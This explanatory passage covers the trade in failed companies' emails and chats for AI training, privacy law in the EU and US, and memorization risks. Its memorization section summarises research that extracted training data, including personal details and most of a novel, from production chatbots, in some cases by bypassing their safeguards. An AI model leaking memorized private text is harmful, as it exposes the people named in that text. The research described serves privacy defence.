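This is 0.04% of the 300T stock and would postpone a shortage by about four hours. With the August figures, the total is only 0.01T. The code adds only about 0.3 billion tokens. The 91 million files would add another 0.09T if they averaged 1,000 tokens of text. Removing duplicates would shrink the total considerably, since an email to twenty colleagues may be in the archive twenty-one times.

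It would take the emails and chats of about 250 such airlines to match the 30T tokens Microsoft used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1. Google paid roughly $80 per million tokens of emails and chats, counted before duplicates were removed. At that price, another 300T tokens would cost $24 billion, if that much were for sale.

### The trade in closed companies' records

Spirit was unusual mainly in its size. In April 2026 SimpleClosure, which handles the paperwork for startups shutting down, launched a service called Asset Hub to sell those startups' code, emails and chats. TechSpot reported that the firm had already arranged nearly 100 such sales over the previous year, at $10,000 to $100,000 per company. By October the number had passed 150, and nearly half of the shutdowns it handled included a sale of code or data, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup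 Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026), a summary of the magazine's investigation.

The largest sums in this market are mostly forecasts and offers. SimpleClosure expected to return more than $10 million to startups by the end of 2026. But its first hundred or so sales had recovered a little over $1 million, or about $10,000 each, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*.

| Company | Records | Price |
|---|---|---|
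| A cryptocurrency startup | Code, files and chats | About $25,000 for the code and probably $15,000 for the rest |
| cielo24, a captioning company | 13 years of chats, emails and work tickets | Several hundred thousand dollars |
| Warmly, an AI startup | Chats, code, files and meeting transcripts | Offers of up to $300,000, all refused |
| Companies that brokers approached | Emails, documents, chats and tickets | $350,000 to $1.8 million, as advertised in the pitches |
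| Spirit Airlines | Most internal records | $10 million |

Forbes' *AI’s New Training Data* described the cielo24 sale, which included everything from jokes on Slack to emails about employees' frustrations. Mercor made its offer to Warmly eight days after Warmly announced that the software company HubSpot would buy it. Warmly's founder turned down Mercor and several other data companies, according to *报价30万美元！AI开始“吃”倒闭公司的聊天记录了* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency 财联社.

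A company that is still trading has more reason than a bankrupt one to refuse to sell its records, because it has trade secrets, customers and staff to protect. Brokers are approaching such companies anyway. According to Newsroom America's *WIRED Reports Data Brokers Pitching Corporate Files to AI Labs* (2026), WIRED reviewed pitches that offered one-time fees of up to $1.8 million, and one email that raised the possibility of $2 million. The brokers also claimed that AI developers spend more than $45 billion on private data, but they have an interest in persuading companies to sell, and the one disclosed turnover is far smaller. Protege, a marketplace for training data, had handled at least $100 million of deals in 2026 by mid-August, up from about $30 million in the same period of 2025, 财联社 reports.

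AI developers also buy company data, either directly or through companies that prepare it for them. In December 2025 the training-data company Turing announced Project Lazarus, a programme to buy complete code collections, design documents and internal wikis from failed startups. *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX, which develops Grok, has discussed buying defunct startups' customer records, a category that Spirit had kept out of its sale. The proceeds of these sales usually go to creditors and investors, not to the employees who wrote the messages.

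### From old tickets to training environments

Perrigo (2026), in *Why Google Bid $10 Million for a Failed Airline's Data*, links the purchase to AI companies' ambition to automate white-collar work. For that purpose, how the records connect to each other matters more than how many tokens they contain.

Suppose an employee reports in a ticket that the crew schedule page will not load. In the chat, two engineers rule out a network fault, and one of them finds that a recent update broke the page. Someone emails the crews to say when the page will be back, and the code history contains the repair.

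A developer can turn these records into a *training environment*, a simulated workplace or task in which an AI agent practises and is scored. The environment restores the code to its state before the repair, gives the agent the ticket and the earlier messages, and hides everything that came later. The agent can search the files, ask simulated colleagues questions and change the code. The environment runs the company's own software tests on the result and rewards the agent if the code passes. Spirit's data is well suited to this because it includes automated test results as well as code.

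The agent can attempt such a task thousands of times, so a ticket of a few hundred tokens can provide far more training than its length suggests. If one in a hundred of Spirit's IT tickets became a usable task, Google would get about 6,700 tasks at a purchase price of $1,500 each, before the cost of removing personal details and building the environments. Google's bid is easier to understand as a price per task than as a price per token.

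Surge AI buys company records to build environments of this kind. According to Newsroom America, Nick Heiner, who leads the work, told MIT Technology Review that variety and depth matter more than volume, so a good chat archive from one firm may be worth more than all of another firm's chats, emails and calendars. Old archives are also useful because employees wrote their emails in 2018 without help from a chatbot, so a developer can use them without worrying about training on another model's output.

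Most office work is harder to score than code. If an analyst raised the fare to Orlando by $10, the records show the change and perhaps how many seats the airline sold afterwards, but not what would have happened at another price. An environment that rewards the agent for copying the analyst teaches it Spirit's habits, good or bad. Futurism asks whether the practices of a failed company are the best preparation for success in business. This is a serious concern for fares and strategy, but less so for fixing a web page or matching an invoice to an order, because a failing company can still do those tasks well.

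Another uncertainty is whether skills learned from one company's data carry over to others. According to SmarterArticles, Heiner told TIME that buying Spirit's data is reasonable for a developer who expects an agent to apply what it learns there to other industries. An agent may learn how to investigate a fault in any company's software, or it may learn only how to use Spirit's systems, which nobody uses any more.

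According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review noted in October 2026 that no company had released tests comparing training on real company records with the alternatives. The closest evidence is the success of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained with real customers' prompts. This evidence is weak because prompts show what people ask for, not how they work, which is what company records are supposed to teach. High prices are also weak evidence that the records help, because $10 million is a small amount for Google to risk.

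A proper test would train two copies of the same agent for the same number of attempts, one in environments built from real records and the other in environments invented by a model. It would then compare them on tasks from a company new to both. The larger AI developers could afford to run this test, but they have little reason to publish the result, since evidence that real records work clearly better would raise the price of the next archive.

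## Privacy law and the risk that models repeat private text

Google needed a judge's approval to train on Spirit's emails, but most training on private text never comes before a court. Privacy law limits this training, and the limits differ sharply between Europe and the United States.

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. A company needs a legal basis to use such data. For AI training, it usually claims a legitimate interest, which allows it to use the data without consent if it passes a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, explains how the test applies to AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

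### The legitimate-interest test

First, the company needs an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. Few developers will fail this step, since the EDPB gives building a chatbot to assist users as an example of such an interest.

Second, the training must be necessary, which means that the data serves the stated purpose and there is no less intrusive way of achieving it. If a model built without personal data would achieve the purpose, the company may not use personal data. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 makes necessity harder for other developers to argue, because it shows that a leading company can pre-train a model while leaving out nearly all private customer data. A developer has a better case if it wants something that public text lacks, such as examples of users correcting a chatbot.

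Third, people's interests and rights must not outweigh the company's interest. Regulators consider how sensitive the data is, how many people it concerns, what harm could follow and whether those people could reasonably have expected this use. Their expectations depend partly on whether they had made the data public and whether they gave it to the company directly. The EDPB warns that mentioning training in a privacy policy does not by itself create such an expectation.

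A company can strengthen its case at this step with safeguards that go beyond its legal duties. It could replace real names with invented ones, wait between collecting data and training on it so that people have time to object, or let people opt out without giving a reason. Even then, the balance can go against the company. In a 2023 case about Meta's advertising, the EU's Court of Justice doubted that "product improvement" could override users' rights, given the scale of the processing and that users could not reasonably expect it.

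### Meta's training on public posts

In March 2024, Meta told Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC), its lead regulator in the EU, that it planned to train on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. After the DPC raised concerns, Meta paused the plan in June, and the DPC asked the EDPB for the opinion described above. Meta then revised its plan by making its objection form easier to use, giving people more notice and adding measures to remove identifying details, according to the *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025). The DPC let training begin on 27 May 2025 and required Meta to report on the safeguards that October.

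noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, had filed complaints in 11 countries in 2024 and threatened a class action in May 2025. It argued that Meta should ask for consent, and that even if only a tenth of its European users agreed, Meta would have enough text to learn European languages. This is a good argument about quantity, but it does not answer the worry that people who opt in are unrepresentative.

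In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court in Cologne refused a German consumer association's request for an urgent order to stop Meta's training. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in a chatbot adapted to regional customs. The association had suggested synthetic data, anonymised data and people's conversations with Meta AI as alternatives, but the court found no reliable alternative that would work as well.

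The balancing of interests was a closer question. The court found that users could have expected this training only for posts made after 26 June 2024, when Meta had first planned to start. For older posts, it relied on the opt-out and Meta's other safeguards. It acknowledged that people who appear in someone else's posts cannot use the opt-out, but thought the risk to them was low.

The GDPR has stricter rules for sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, the court held that users who included such information about themselves in a public post had made it public. For sensitive information about other people, it held that the GDPR's ban on processing applies only once the person concerned asks for removal. The court was unsure about this and left open a referral to the Court of Justice in full proceedings. Because this was an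 urgent case, Meta only had to show that its account of the facts was more likely than not.

Other companies have had mixed results in Europe. In August 2024, X agreed in an Irish court to stop training Grok on European posts collected between May and August of that year, and the commitment later became permanent. In April 2025, the Irish regulator opened a formal inquiry into X's training. LinkedIn at first left Europeans out of its training data, but in November 2025 it began training on their profiles and public posts. It excluded private messages and let users opt out. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without first establishing a legal basis, but a court in Rome reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026.

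### Why private messages are different

The Cologne court's reasoning depends on the posts being public. Anyone could already read them or find them through a search engine, so the court saw little new harm in training on them. Users could also keep a post out of training by making it private. Neither point applies to private messages. If a model repeats one, it may reveal something that only two people knew, and the recipient cannot control the sender's settings.

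A separate law, the ePrivacy Directive, protects the confidentiality of communications. It generally forbids messaging services from storing or monitoring message content for their own purposes without the consent of the users concerned, which probably means everyone in the conversation. Letting users opt out would not satisfy this rule.

Conversations with a chatbot fall in between. The company is a party to them and can tell users directly what it does with the text. But they are not public, and people tell a chatbot things they would not post. The Cologne ruling does not settle their status, because the consumer association limited its request to public posts.

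### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. It would add an article to the GDPR confirming that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and run AI. In April 2026 the member states' draft explicitly rejected the article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. Five weeks later, similar language was back in a draft, according to Tar and Newman's *AI systems may rely on ‘legitimate interest,’ EU simplification package draft says* (2026).

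On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed on a version called Article 88bis, which would not require consent. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus* that the balancing test and people's right to object would remain. A training set could contain sensitive data only incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties.

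noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the article a "digital expropriation". It says that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who have never been their customers and for chats written decades ago. On Cornelißen's reading this goes too far, since a company would still have to weigh its interest against people's rights. noyb is right, though, that the safeguards the Council mentions mostly exist already. The article would make training easier to defend in court, and that matters most where the balance is close, as it would be for old chats.

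The Council's text could also affect the trade in company records. Under a new rule on pseudonymised data, where codes replace names, such data would not count as personal if the buyer cannot identify the people it describes. The GDPR might therefore not apply when a developer buys a European airline's emails in this form. The developer would have to be unable to identify anyone in them, which is as hard to ensure here as with Spirit's emails.

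None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, reports that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, but Germany's main complaints were about other parts of the package. Negotiations with the Council can't start until the European Parliament settles its own position, which it expects to do in February 2027. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that members have proposed over 1,500 amendments. Parliament's two lead negotiators openly disagree, with Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejecting any compromise on data protection and Aura Salla, a conservative, wanting real deregulation.

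### The United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. Separate laws cover health records, children's data and a few other areas. Outside those areas, a company may usually train on what its users type, as long as it does not mislead them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces that limit through its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices.

In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to quietly rewrite a privacy policy to allow AI training on data they had already collected under a different promise. A company can largely avoid this problem by announcing the change and applying it only to new data. Anthropic's 2025 policy change mostly followed this approach, although old conversations became available for training if users resumed them.

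The FTC can also make a company delete a model. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, told users that it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned it on, but it was on by default for most users. The company used some of the photos to develop its face recognition technology and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. In a 2021 settlement, it agreed to delete the photos and the models and algorithms it had built with them. For a large AI developer, losing a model would be far worse than a fine. But Everalbum was small and agreed to the order, so the case gives little indication of whether a court would order a developer to delete a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train.

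The FTC's recent work has mostly concerned children and broken privacy promises. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and what they do with data from conversations. Its revised rules on children's data, which companies had to follow from April 2026, require separate parental consent before a service passes a child's data to others for AI training. In March 2026 it settled with the dating site OkCupid, which it accused of violating its privacy policy in 2014 by giving an AI company nearly three million users' photos.

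About twenty US states have general privacy laws, and some now mention AI training. Since January 2026, California has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains personal information. Since July 2026, Connecticut has required companies to tell people whether they use personal data to train large language models. These laws make companies disclose more about training, but they do not require opt-in consent to train on adults' ordinary chats.

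Private lawsuits are difficult partly because outsiders cannot see what a company trained on. In January 2025, a LinkedIn customer sued the company, alleging that it had used private messages to train AI. LinkedIn denied this and showed the customer's lawyers supporting evidence, and they withdrew the case within days.

### How models store text

The legal arguments depend partly on the fact that models can reproduce passages from their training data. Researchers call this *memorization*. Each time a passage comes up in training, small adjustments to the model's parameters make the model more likely to produce its wording. If a passage appears hundreds of times, these adjustments add up until the model can reproduce it word for word.

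Unusual text is also at risk. A model can complete "thank you for your" from general knowledge of English, but no general pattern predicts a stranger's phone number, so the model can only get the number right by storing it.

To measure memorization, researchers give a model the start of a passage from its training data and check whether it continues word for word. Carlini, Ippolito and colleagues (2022) ran this test on open models of 125 million to 6 billion parameters in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*. They selected passages with different numbers of copies in the training set and counted a passage as memorized if the model reproduced its next 50 tokens exactly. Memorization rose steadily with the number of copies and with model size. A model ten times larger reproduced about 19 percentage points more of the sample. Longer prompts also increased the share of passages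 the largest model completed, from 33% with 50 tokens of context to 65% with 450. The researchers estimated that this model had memorized at least 1% of its whole training set.

Developers train a chatbot to hold a conversation, so it rarely continues a document in this way. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, found that this training hides memorized text but does not remove it. They spent about $200 on queries that disrupted ChatGPT's usual behaviour, then compared its output with roughly ten terabytes of web text. They recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training data. Nearly 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorized personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses.

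Later production models have reproduced much longer texts. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to recover the first Harry Potter novel from four of them. They recovered about 77% of it from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70% from Grok 3 without bypassing any safeguards. They recovered 96% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet after bypassing its safeguards, and only 4% from GPT-4.1. These models are no longer the newest. A famous novel is also an extreme case, because the web contains many copies and quotations of it, while most private emails exist in only a few mailboxes.

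*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) estimates the upper limit. The researchers trained small models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so anything a model could predict it must have stored. The models held about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that also holds for much larger models, one with a trillion parameters could store

3.6 × 10¹² bits ÷ 8 = 450 gigabytes.

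This capacity is only 0.12 bits a token when spread over 30T tokens, the size of Microsoft's pre-training set, so the model could store only a small fraction of the text. Most individual messages in such a set would probably leave no recoverable trace. But the limit gives much less protection to a small archive that a developer trains on repeatedly. Spirit's emails and chats, at an estimated 0.12T tokens and four bytes a token, come to about 480 gigabytes. A trillion-parameter model could in principle store almost all of that text, and more if it compressed it.

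### Protections and what they cost

The cheapest protection is to remove duplicates from the training data, which also saves computing power and does not harm the model. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that models produced a passage that appeared ten times in the training set about a thousand times as often as one that appeared once. However, removing exact copies solves only part of the problem. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models*, found that an altered copy can add up to 80% as much to memorization as an exact one. Company email is full of altered copies, because people quote, forward and edit each other's messages.

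Developers can also remove names, numbers and addresses before training. Software finds most of these, but it cannot reliably detect when a description of someone's illness or quarrel with a manager identifies them. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) found that removing some people's details and retraining a model could cause it to output other people's details that it had not output before.

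An output filter blocks any of the model's answers that match the training data. This works against exact copying, but Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) showed in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* that a model can get past such a filter with small changes in wording or style. Paraphrasing a medical secret does as much harm as repeating it word for word, whereas a loose paraphrase of a novel may do little damage.

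Only differential privacy gives a mathematical guarantee. At each step of training, the developer limits how much any one example can change the model and then adds random noise. Suppose that two training sets, D and D′, differ in one example. For any set S of possible models, the training method M must satisfy

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model released in September 2025, with ε = 2. Adding or removing one training example could therefore make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely, apart from the allowance δ. Google detected no memorization when it prompted the model with the openings of training passages.

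The privacy protection greatly reduced the model's quality. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions in TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 40% for Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, it scored 26% against 38%. Most of those questions have four options, so its score was barely better than guessing. Google described VaultGemma's overall performance as comparable to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier.

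VaultGemma's privacy guarantee applies to single passages of 1,024 tokens, not to people, so someone whose details appear in hundreds of emails gets much weaker protection. Protecting everything one person wrote would take more noise or more data. Differentially private training also suppresses rare facts, including the specialised knowledge that public text lacks and that is the main reason to buy private records. It is better suited to learning common patterns, as in Apple's work on email summaries.

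### Why deleting a chat does not remove it from a model

When a user deletes a chat, the company can erase the stored text and leave it out of future training sets, but this does not change a model that has already trained on it. Training on the chat slightly changed many of the model's parameters, as did training on billions of other passages, and there is no record of which passage caused which change. The only sure way to remove the chat's influence is to retrain the model without it, and no company will spend millions of dollars to do that for one user.

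Researchers have developed methods, called *machine unlearning*, that adjust a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. These methods take less computation than retraining, but later changes to the model can undo much of their effect. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* that models still had about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose after unlearning. The figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored the parameters with less precision, a routine step called quantization that reduces the memory a model needs.

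The law does not yet fully address this risk. The EDPB considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it is insignificant. Otherwise, the GDPR can still apply to the model itself. A 2024 amendment to California's privacy law, in force since January 2025, clarifies that personal information can exist in an AI system capable of outputting it. People could then, in principle, ask a company to delete their data from a model as well as from its files, but companies mostly offer to leave the data out of the next model. Meta told the Cologne court that it would do this, and that the information would fade as new models replaced old ones.
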